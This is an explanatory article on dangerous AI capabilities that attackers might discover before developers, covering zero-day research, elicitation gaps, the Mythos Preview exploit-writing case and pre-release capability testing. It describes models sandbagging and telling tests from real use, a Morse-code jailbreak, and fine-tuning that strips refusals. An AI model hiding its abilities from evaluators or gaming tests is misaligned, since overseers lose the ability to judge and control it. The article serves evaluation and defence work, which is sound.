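# When attackers discover a hidden AI capability before defenders do

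## What it means for attackers to know first

An AI model can have abilities that its developer has never seen it use. People come across them after release, when they prompt the model in a new way, connect it to other software or train it further. Most of these discoveries are harmless and many are useful, but a few could help people do serious damage. If attackers find one of these dangerous abilities first, the defenders who might have stopped them keep planning for a less capable model than the one attackers have.

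Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model. Its staff have tested it on finding security flaws in the record-keeping software that small hospitals use, and it did poorly. Three weeks later, a criminal group connects the model to an ordinary code-analysis program, lets it work on a single target for days instead of minutes, and steadily finds serious flaws. The group tells nobody, so anyone who reads the company's test results still concludes that the model is weak at this. Hospitals do not change their security budgets, and the makers of the software see no reason to hurry.

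The ability in this invented case was a *latent capability* until the group's experiment. A latent capability is something a model can do with some prompt, tool setup or further training, but that nobody has yet observed. The ability is also a *dual-use capability*, meaning it can be used for both protection and harm, because the software's makers could run the same setup and repair what it finds. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, more computing time or further training. The criminals did more elicitation than the company's testers did.

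*Attackers* are people or groups who would use a capability to cause harm, from lone criminals to states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites companies' own security analyses showing that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. *Defenders* are those who could prevent or limit the harm: model developers, software maintainers, security teams, bodies that screen orders for dangerous materials, and governments. They rarely act as a single group, and the developer in the example might learn of the problem weeks before any hospital does.

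### An ability, a flaw and a jailbreak

A model's ability to find errors is separate from the errors themselves. An error in the hospital software exists whether or not anybody owns an AI model, and it is gone once the maintainers have repaired it and the hospitals have installed the repair. The model can still find other errors, so the group points its setup at the next program.

A jailbreak is a prompt or trick that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. It removes the refusal but adds no ability. A developer who trains a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions already assumes that the model could supply them, so defenders can prepare for the harm even if the particular trick surprises them. They have had no reason to prepare for a latent capability they don't know about. Attackers may not even need a jailbreak to use it, because the developer didn't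 think the model could do the task and so didn't train it to refuse.

The line between a jailbreak and a hidden capability is sometimes blurry. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that consistently provided bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after release. By the definitions above, this is mostly a jailbreak, though the model's fluency in Morse may have been an overlooked ability.

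### The zero-day

The idea of attackers knowing first comes from computer security, which has dealt with the problem for decades. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines a vulnerability as a bug that creates a security weakness and an exploit as code that takes advantage of one. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability for which the vendor has released no fix, often because the vendor does not know about it. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has known. The most famous case is Stuxnet, a malicious program that used four zero-days in Microsoft software to get into Iran's nuclear programme.

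Attackers can keep such secrets for years. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private research group whose products governments use. The exploits and their underlying flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the group's stock in a year. Ablon's slides on *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* put the share at 0.87 percent over 90 days and 40 percent over the full 14 years. These figures count only flaws that became public, not those that a rival attacker had also found and kept quiet, so the true overlap may well be higher. They also predate AI tools. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that AI agents now let many parties find the same flaw independently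 and with little effort, which would shorten the time such flaws stay secret.

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched records of files downloaded on 11 million computers for malicious files that had appeared before the public learned of the flaws they exploited. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to have been used in zero-day attacks. The attacks had run for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. Bilge and Dumitras call an undisclosed flaw a "free pass" because the vendor cannot patch it and antivirus software that matches known signatures has no signature for it.

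The analogy between zero-days and AI capabilities is good but loose. A zero-day is one error in one product that somebody maintains. A capability like the one in the invented case is a way of producing zero-days in many products, and it may have no single owner who can remove it. It also comes in degrees, because a model's performance depends on the tools and effort behind it. Even for software, Ablon and Bogart warn against classifying flaws only as secret or public, since a vendor may fix a flaw without announcing it and a widely known flaw may stay unpatched.

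### Four states of knowledge

At any moment, attackers, defenders, both or neither may know of a harmful capability. Here, "defenders know" means that at least one defender knows of the capability and can act on that knowledge.

| Who knows | What attackers can do | What defenders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Use the methods they already have; stumble on the capability by experimenting | Search for it; strengthen general protections such as backups and fast patching |
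| Only attackers | Choose targets and timing, and stay quiet so that the advantage lasts | Rely on general protections; investigate damage they cannot explain |
| Only defenders | Carry on with older methods; go looking if something defenders do gives them a hint | Restrict access to the model, repair what the capability would expose, warn others in private |
| Both | Use it fast and widely before countermeasures arrive | Build and spread countermeasures in the open, while attacks go on |

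A defender who knows nothing cannot tell the first row of this table from the second, because both look like an ordinary week. The difference usually shows only afterwards, and sometimes not even then. Bilge and Dumitras say that it is generally impossible to establish when criminals or the vendor discovered a flaw, or which of them did so first, so they had to use the date of public disclosure instead.

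Harm may peak after a flaw becomes public, rather than while only attackers know about it. Most of the zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras identified hit few machines, as one would expect of attackers who want to keep a flaw secret. After disclosure, attacks using the same flaws increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000, because many more criminals knew what to try and many users had not yet installed the fix. The sample is small and old, with eighteen flaws from 2008 to 2011, but the mechanism is clear enough. Defenders can do least while only attackers know about a flaw and can choose their victims. Disclosure may lead to far more attacks, but it also lets defenders work on the cause.

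Ablon and Bogart sorted zero-days in a similar way, by whether one's own side (Blue), its adversaries (Red), both, or the public knew of them. Their Blue includes governments that keep flaws to use in attacks, which complicates the third row. Disclosing a flaw strengthens Blue's own defences if both sides know of it, but deprives Blue of a weapon if only Blue does. A government that both protects networks and breaks into them would face the same choice about whether to disclose a newly found AI capability, and would count as both attacker and defender.

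### Exclusive window, response time and head start

The states follow one another, and how long each lasts matters. The *exclusive window* is the time when attackers know of a capability and defenders do not. The *response time* is how long defenders need to put a working countermeasure in place once they know of the capability. A *head start* is the time when defenders have or know of a capability that attackers do not yet have.

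Call the day attackers learn of the capability *a*, the day defenders learn of it *d*, and the response time *R*. Attackers can then use the capability against unprotected targets for

*E* = max(0, *d* + *R* − *a*).

If attackers learn first, the exclusive window is *d* − *a*, and the exposure is that window plus the full response time. If defenders learn first, their head start is *a* − *d*, and the exposure is the response time minus that head start, with a minimum of zero. If the criminal group discovers the capability on day 20 after release, the company learns of it on day 140, and protecting the hospitals takes 60 days, then the exclusive window is 120 days and the exposure is 180 days. If the company had found the capability 40 days before the group did, the exposure would have been 20 days. A head start of 60 days or more would have reduced it to zero.

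Under the formula, attackers can strike on the day they learn of a capability, which overstates their speed. In Ablon and Bogart's data, the median time from finding an exploitable flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days. The formula also overstates defenders' speed by treating a countermeasure as reaching every system at once. Bilge and Dumitras distinguish the day a vendor releases a patch from the day the last vulnerable machine receives it, and the gap can last years.

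That second simplification matters more, because of an asymmetry that Landolt and colleagues take as their starting point. An attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and strike, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing, ship it, and wait for users to install it. If both sides learn of the flaw on the same day, the attacker normally finishes first, so defenders need a head start. For ordinary software flaws, this has come from coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a problem before telling the public. When attackers and defenders both draw their ability from the same AI model, Landolt and colleagues argue, the head start depends on the developer's decision about who gets the model and when. Mozilla had such a head start when it used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before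 the model's public release.

### How the problem entered AI research

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, contains an early statement of the problem for AI. It notes that people sometimes discover a model's capabilities only after its release. In one harmless example, users of a model that handled images and text eventually noticed that its pictures became markedly better if they added "generated by Unreal Engine" to the request (Unreal Engine is video-game software). The model could make the better pictures all along, but nobody had known how to ask for them. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that careful prompting of later models might similarly bring out instructions for building bombs. They urged large research groups to start scanning models for abilities nobody had yet observed, and suggested that predicting a model's abilities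 from its trained parameters alone might reveal "latent capabilities" that standard prompts miss.

Two years later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) named this difficulty the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" and made it one of three reasons for governments to regulate the most capable models. They argued partly that particular skills can appear quite suddenly as models grow, even while overall performance improves smoothly. Researchers dispute this, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge. But an ability that grows gradually will also go unseen if nobody tests for it, and a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to test them all. Users also keep adding to what a model can do after release. They had already found, for instance, that telling a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems, and that giving it a calculator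 or a search engine let it do more although the model itself had not changed.

Anderljung and colleagues note in a footnote that a developer may learn how important it was to keep a model from spreading only after someone has published, reproduced or stolen it. How bad that is depends on how the model was released. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*, change them and run the model in private. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) sums this up as "no undo button". A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor its use and restrict it after a late discovery. Theft or a leak can turn restricted access into open access. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several public websites.

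Attackers may discover a dangerous capability first even though the developer had the model before they did. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that the companies that spend most on training will generally be the first to have a model with a new dangerous capability. But without rigorous testing, some capabilities may become apparent only once the model is widely available, including to people who mean harm. More recent assessments still raise this concern. *The Singapore Consensus* holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder to do reliably because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

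## How a released model can hide an ability

Every test of a model uses a particular prompt, a limit on how long the model may work, one version of its trained parameters, and perhaps some tools. A model that succeeds can do the task, but one that fails may still succeed in a better setup that someone else finds. The best performance anyone has observed is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

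Call one combination of prompt, tools, working time and extra training a setup, *s*, and let *P*(*s*) be the model's performance on some task under that setup. Testers try the setups in a set *T*. The most determined user can try those in a set *U*. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what that user could get the model to do and what the testers got it to do:

*G* = (max of *P*(*s*) over *U*) − (max of *P*(*s*) over *T*).

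If the user can try everything the testers tried, the gap is zero or positive. Testers know the second term but have to guess the first. The set *U* keeps growing after release, while the developer's published results stay the same.

All this assumes the score is sound. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model sometimes referred to published walkthroughs when asked to exploit known flaws in the Linux operating system, so some successes may partly reflect memory. And a model that calls every piece of code flawed would get full marks on a test that contains only flawed code.

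### Four ways to get more out of the same model

The easiest change to make is to the prompt. In 2022, for example, Kojima and colleagues showed that adding the words "Let's think step by step" was enough to produce the gain from step-by-step reasoning. A model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, so later steps can build on the intermediate results it has written out. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements of this sort in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, whose title states their finding.

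Developers now train models to reason step by step by default, so asking them to do so adds little, but other prompts still matter. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that better prompts raised the score of a model trained to hide part of its skill by 8 percentage points on a set of hacking exercises. Different models responded to different prompts, and seemingly unrelated prompts sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models just as much. Testers therefore have little idea how a model will respond to a prompt they haven't tried.

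Tools and scaffolding can add more ability. Scaffolding is the software around a model that divides up the work, runs programs for it and feeds back the results. The security firm SRLabs gave Gemma 4, a cheap model that runs locally, a single large prompt for a code review and got incomplete results. When SRLabs split the same job into six small tasks, the model produced usable findings with line numbers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. With the benchmark's standard scaffolding, only Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit. One other model produced two, but only with a proprietary scaffold. Two out of 41 is a poor score, but it shows that the model can sometimes produce a complete exploit, and an attacker may need only one.

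Computing time matters because a model that rarely succeeds will eventually succeed if somebody pays for enough attempts. If each attempt works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. One run, which cost under $50, found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old error that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. At a success rate of one in a thousand, ten attempts would find such a flaw about 1 percent of the time, and a thousand attempts about 63 percent. This estimate is rough because the runs started from different files instead of repeating one task, but a tester who stopped after ten runs would very probably have missed the flaw.

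Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples, which adjusts its parameters towards a particular kind of task. When Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned the model mentioned above on one correct worked example from the hacking exercises, its score rose by 35 points, compared with 8 from prompting. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but users of a hosted model can do so only if the provider offers it, so for them the set *U* may be smaller.

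People can combine these methods, and no tester can try every combination. A model may also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

Missed abilities are hard to study directly because researchers know of only a few natural cases, and an ability that everybody has missed leaves no record. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding abilities themselves. They trained a capable model to imitate good answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't, so anyone without the password sees a weak model. The researchers could then try to recover the good performance without the password and compare the result with the model's performance when given the password.

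A model can possess a capability without exhibiting it. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional would is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. The capability is hidden from any tester who does not know a prompt that works. Latent capabilities also include ones that need tools or further training.

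Fine-tuning on correct answers worked very well for recovering the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because each carries less information. Examples from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

Fine-tuning the locked model on mediocre answers gave mediocre results, however many examples the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens the ones a grader marks correct, depended on how well the model performed at the start. On competition mathematics, the model produced so few correct solutions that training had little to strengthen. This is a problem for anyone looking for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write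 the correct examples and the model may produce too few correct attempts for reinforcement learning to work.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods for recovering hidden abilities in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They used password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, in which further training diverts the model's internal activity away from the hidden ability. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but activation steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Activation steering adds a fixed push to the numbers inside a model while it runs.

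Le and colleagues then overturned part of that verdict. They first found a direction *v* along which the model's internal state *h* differed between honest and locked answers. Instead of adding a push along it, they set the state to the value *t* that it takes when the model answers honestly:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*.

The middle term removes the state's component along that direction, and the last term writes in the honest value. Across eleven password-locked models, this edit recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on multiple-choice questions. On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99 and 94 percent for two but only 44 percent for a third. It failed on circuit-broken models because they divert the activity again at later stages.

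Le and colleagues also found why smaller changes to the internal value had failed. In the model they examined most closely, performance stayed at the locked level until they had moved the value about 61 percent of the way to its honest setting, and then it jumped. A tester who had moved it only halfway would have seen no improvement and might reasonably have concluded that the model had no hidden ability. No one knows whether naturally hidden abilities have similar thresholds.

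Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, had some success with a different kind of edit. They compared four models when instructed to answer well and when given a reason to answer badly, then switched off the small components whose activity had lost the most coordination with related ones. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random components did, and reduced normal accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Both editing methods rely on comparing the model when it performs badly with the same model when it performs well. In their main experiments, Le and colleagues got the better performance by giving the model its password, which someone searching for an unknown ability would not have.

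All of these experimenters knew that there was something to recover. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a game in which the searchers did not know which models were hiding an ability. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on certain tests, and another team tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading outputs, trying prompts and examining internal activity, the second team had classified only one model correctly. It wrongly classified all three ordinary models as underperforming, including a small public one that the first team had padded with layers that did nothing. Once the rules allowed fine-tuning, the second team classified two of the five models correctly.

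Analysis after the game confirmed that fine-tuning on one correct example from the relevant test would have brought out the full performance of both underperforming models, but the team ran out of time to try it everywhere. Fine-tuning on examples from other tests did not help with the model that hid only its hacking skill. So the most reliable method recovers an ability only once somebody suspects it and can give the model a correct example. Greenblatt's group and Taylor's both warn that artificial locks may be easier to undo than natural ones.

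### How Mythos Preview's hacking ability appeared

Claude Mythos Preview is a natural example, though it differs from a locked model in important ways. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. A month earlier, it had described its public model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In internal tests, Opus 4.6 almost never produced an exploit without human help.

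Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could turn flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and Mozilla had since repaired them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and came close in 29 more attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines malicious code to one part of the program, so these exploits alone could not take over a real user's computer. In other work, Mythos Preview got through such barriers, in one case by combining four separate flaws.

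A broader comparison used about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, with one run at each, and graded the resulting crashes on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third level, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, which means full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for any of this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. This is the developer's own account of its training, but it is plausible, because writing an exploit involves much of the same work as fixing an ordinary bug: reading code closely, guessing how it fails, testing the guess and trying again.

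Getting the model to show this ability took little effort. The researchers put it in an isolated computer with a program's source code and, in a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. They had it rank the files by how likely each was to contain a serious flaw, ran many copies in parallel, and asked a final copy to check the reports. Anthropic engineers with no security training made similar requests in the evening and found complete, working exploits in the morning. None of these requests needed anything like a password. The first people to make them happened to work for Anthropic, but a criminal could have done the same if the company had released the model without checking it.

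The jump may have looked so sudden partly because of how people measured it. An exploit needs several steps to work in a row, and a pass-or-fail test gives no credit for completing most of them. In an invented example, a model that gets each of eight steps right half the time completes the whole exploit in about 0.4 percent of attempts, while a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes it in about 43 percent. Cheng and colleagues describe a pattern that fits this explanation. The V8 benchmark scores intermediate steps, and Opus 4.6 had already made some progress on them that earlier models had not, although it never completed an exploit.

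Anthropic's existing security tests had also become too easy to show how good Mythos Preview was, and when the company announced the model, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough either. The researchers instead had the model search for unknown flaws in real software, partly because it could not have memorised those.

### Whether older models could already do it

The announcement started an argument about how much of this was new. Everyone involved had a commercial interest, because Anthropic sells access to its models and the security companies that replied sell tools for finding flaws.

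Stanislav Fort, who founded AISLE, one of those companies, tested small, cheap models on two of Anthropic's showcase flaws. One was the OpenBSD error, and the other was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, that lets an attacker take complete control of certain servers over a network. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that he gave eight models only the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, explained what the function did, and asked them to look for problems. All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The OpenBSD flaw is much subtler, and only one of the eight explained it in full.

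A reader then gave one of these models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the check with six models, running each three times on each version. They reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the flawed code and in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, so a report was only one and a half times as likely when the flaw was present. If one function in a thousand had such a flaw, a report would raise the odds that a given function had it to about one and a half in a thousand. Ordinary code may cause fewer false alarms than a repaired function that looks almost identical to the flawed one, and one model, GPT-OSS-120b, got all six of its runs right. But for most of the others, "eight out of eight" is weak evidence that they could find flaws in practice.

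The models also suggested ways to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, some of them quite detailed. Fort did not build or run any of these exploits, and he says the test does not show that open models can find and weaponise the flaw from start to finish.

Giving a model the function that contains the flaw also removes most of the search. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test in which five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, received the whole file instead. Semgrep ran each model eight times on each of two flaws, and none of the 80 runs produced a fully correct finding. Semgrep also objects that AISLE's prompts described how the flaws worked.

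But Semgrep's result was only a lower bound. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security used a freely available coding agent and added one step. The model first read the file and divided it into chunks, then a separate copy examined each chunk and could also look elsewhere in the code. Opus 4.6, which had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, found it in three out of three. GPT-5.4 still missed it every time. The two companies scored their results differently and three runs is a small sample, but the scaffolding seems to explain most of Opus 4.6's improvement, since the model was the same.

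Fort's *System Over Model* also answers the objection about isolated code. It describes a simple scanner that has a cheap model write a briefing on each file, search the file for flaws, and then review its own findings over several rounds. The table compares the tests.

| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, isolated code | The flawed function, with an explanation | 8 of 8 models recognised it | 1 of 8 models explained it in full |
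| Semgrep, whole file | The file and a request to find the vulnerability | No fully correct finding in 40 runs | No fully correct finding in 40 runs |
| Semgrep, single function | The flawed function | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found it in 8 of 8 runs each, with part of the mechanism | Opus 4.6 fully correct in 1 of 8 runs, mostly correct in 7 |
| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model divided into chunks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found it in 3 of 3 runs each | Opus 4.6 found it in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
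| Fort, scanner | The file, a briefing and rounds of review | Six models found it in 13 of 18 runs | Not tested |

The review rounds helped reduce false alarms, but detection also fell. Three models took part in both of Fort's experiments. On isolated code, they caught the FreeBSD flaw in nine out of nine runs and raised false alarms in four out of nine on the repaired version. With the scanner, they caught it in six out of nine and raised one false alarm. The comparison is not exact, because with the scanner they also had to work through a whole file of 1,653 lines.

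Fort then ran the scanner on the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, using the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. In ten hours it produced hundreds of candidate errors that passed its own review. Fort's team, with help from coding assistants, checked the 30 to 40 highest-ranked candidates and found several real errors. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another, about 26 years old, whose severity was still undecided. The computing, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100. These results are better evidence than the isolated-code test because nobody told the model where to look and the errors were new, though skilled people still had to sort through the candidates.

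### What was latent and what was new

By the spring of 2026, public models could find serious flaws if somebody built the right software around them and checked the output. Most users had not done this, so the capability was latent. It was already known, though, since AISLE had been finding flaws this way since mid-2025 and Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to find many.

Exploits are harder to judge, because Anthropic's near-zero result for Opus 4.6 seems inconsistent with what outsiders achieved with its public models. On 29 March, nine days before the Mythos announcement, the security firm Calif gave Claude the public advisory about the FreeBSD flaw and asked for an exploit. Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that Claude produced a working one about eight hours later, and that the human was away from the keyboard for much of that time. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an independent company had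 used Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw, but stress that the model needed human guidance and Mythos Preview did not.

That same month, according to Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three*, Calif used a single prompt to Opus 4.6 to start an audit of FreeBSD's network code that produced 39 confirmed findings. Three became working exploits, each giving an attacker complete control of a machine over a network. Praetorian's *FreeBSoD* describes a researcher at another firm who found FreeBSD flaws with Opus 4.6 in a few days and had two working exploits after a further weekend.

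These cases show an elicitation gap between what a developer's tests found and what skilled users could do with the same model. Its size is less clear. The researchers chose their targets and steered the work, so some of the skill was theirs rather than the model's. The targets were also easier to attack than a modern browser. Calif's three exploits attack a rarely used component that trusts any machine able to connect to it, and several standard protections did not apply to the showcase flaw.

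Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6 is clearest where both models faced the same hard targets under the same conditions. In a second benchmark reported by Cheng and colleagues, each model had two hours for each of 898 repaired flaws, with some protections switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. On the V8 benchmark, which kept the browser engine's own sandbox in place, Mythos Preview achieved full control on 21 of the 41 flaws and Opus 4.6 on none. Anthropic ran its own models in both comparisons, but the outside researchers who built the V8 benchmark verified those results.

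The advantage did not extend to every kind of security work. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* ranked 17 setups by the share of known flaws they found in one category, where a website lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. Mythos Preview came 15th. Semgrep judged its answers by a different method than it used for the other setups, so the ranking is only suggestive.

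The evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was a substantial but partial advance over public models. The ability to find flaws was already largely latent in those models, as was some ability to write exploits, for people with the expertise to choose a weak target and guide the work. Mythos Preview added the ability to write exploits reliably against well-defended software with almost no human help. Skilled attackers could probably have had much of the older ability weeks or months before the April announcement, while people without security training gained a great deal from the new one.

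## How developers and governments search before attackers do

Developers and governments use dangerous-capability tests to look for harmful abilities in a model. Each test starts from a harm someone might want to cause and ends in a decision about whether and how to release the model.

### From a threat to a decision

In the invented case, a criminal group used a model's hidden ability to attack small hospitals. To find that ability before the attackers did, testers would first have to describe the threat precisely. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, recommends specifying the harmful outcome, who would cause it, what those people can already do without the model, and which obstacle the model would remove. An explanation of uranium enrichment might help a state that has centrifuges, but it does little for someone without them.

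The testers can't safely attack a hospital or grow a pathogen, so they then build substitute tasks that test the model on the steps where people usually get stuck. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one such biology test from OpenAI. Scientists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not available online. They introduced errors and described the results, and the model had to work out what had gone wrong.

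Stand-in tasks can give misleading results. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. But in another trial, where 153 people did actual laboratory work, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed it.

Next, the testers remove the model's refusals, because a model that declines to answer scores zero whatever it knows. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a test requiring long answers about biological threats because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to stop refusing and gave it extra training in biology, it beat the experts' baseline of about 20 percent.

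Testers then try to elicit the capability, using the prompts, tools, computing time and fine-tuning described earlier, and compare the best result with a threshold. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. A model reaches the higher Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

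The last step is to allow for what the testers missed. If *m* is the best score they got, *τ* the threshold and *g* a margin for the elicitation gap, they should treat the model as dangerous when

*m* + *g* ≥ *τ*.

Choosing *g* is difficult. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, testers who relied on better prompts would have needed a margin of at least 27 points to cover what fine-tuning got out of the same model. That model had learned to hide its skill, and nobody knows the right margin for an ordinary new model. A developer can avoid choosing a number by assuming a model has a dangerous capability until tests rule it out. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity.

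### What a failed test leaves open

A single success proves that the model can do the task in that setup, as long as it didn't cheat. To prevent cheating, Wallace and colleagues had another model list every website that carried solutions to their hacking exercises, and then blocked those sites.

Failure proves much less. Suppose a model fails *n* independent attempts at a task. The highest success rate per attempt that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is

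1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After ten failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, and after a hundred it could be as high as 3 percent. At 3 percent, an attacker who makes 23 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation covers only the setup the testers used, so it puts no limit on what the model could do with better tools.

Testers sometimes choose a weak setup deliberately. To compare models over time, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses simple scaffolding and allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of short hacking tasks. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what models can do. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every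 attempt, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit. In its simulated company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

A model may also change between testing and use. AISI first tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one under the same name. The newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

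### Building the attacker's version first

An attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model, so developers learn little about the worst that people could do with it by testing only the released version. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the worst version itself. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model as that attacker would, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

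The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal collections. They also had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into published laboratory procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text.

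The biology training raised scores substantially on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. But the fine-tuned model beat a version of o3 without refusals on only one of OpenAI's own four tests, by a single point. OpenAI had placed o3 below the High level. The fine-tuned model also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival, with browsing.

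The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the rise could have been chance. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the trained model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional-level ones. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches. These problems were unrelated to security, and training on hacking exercises did not fix them.

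According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI released gpt-oss.

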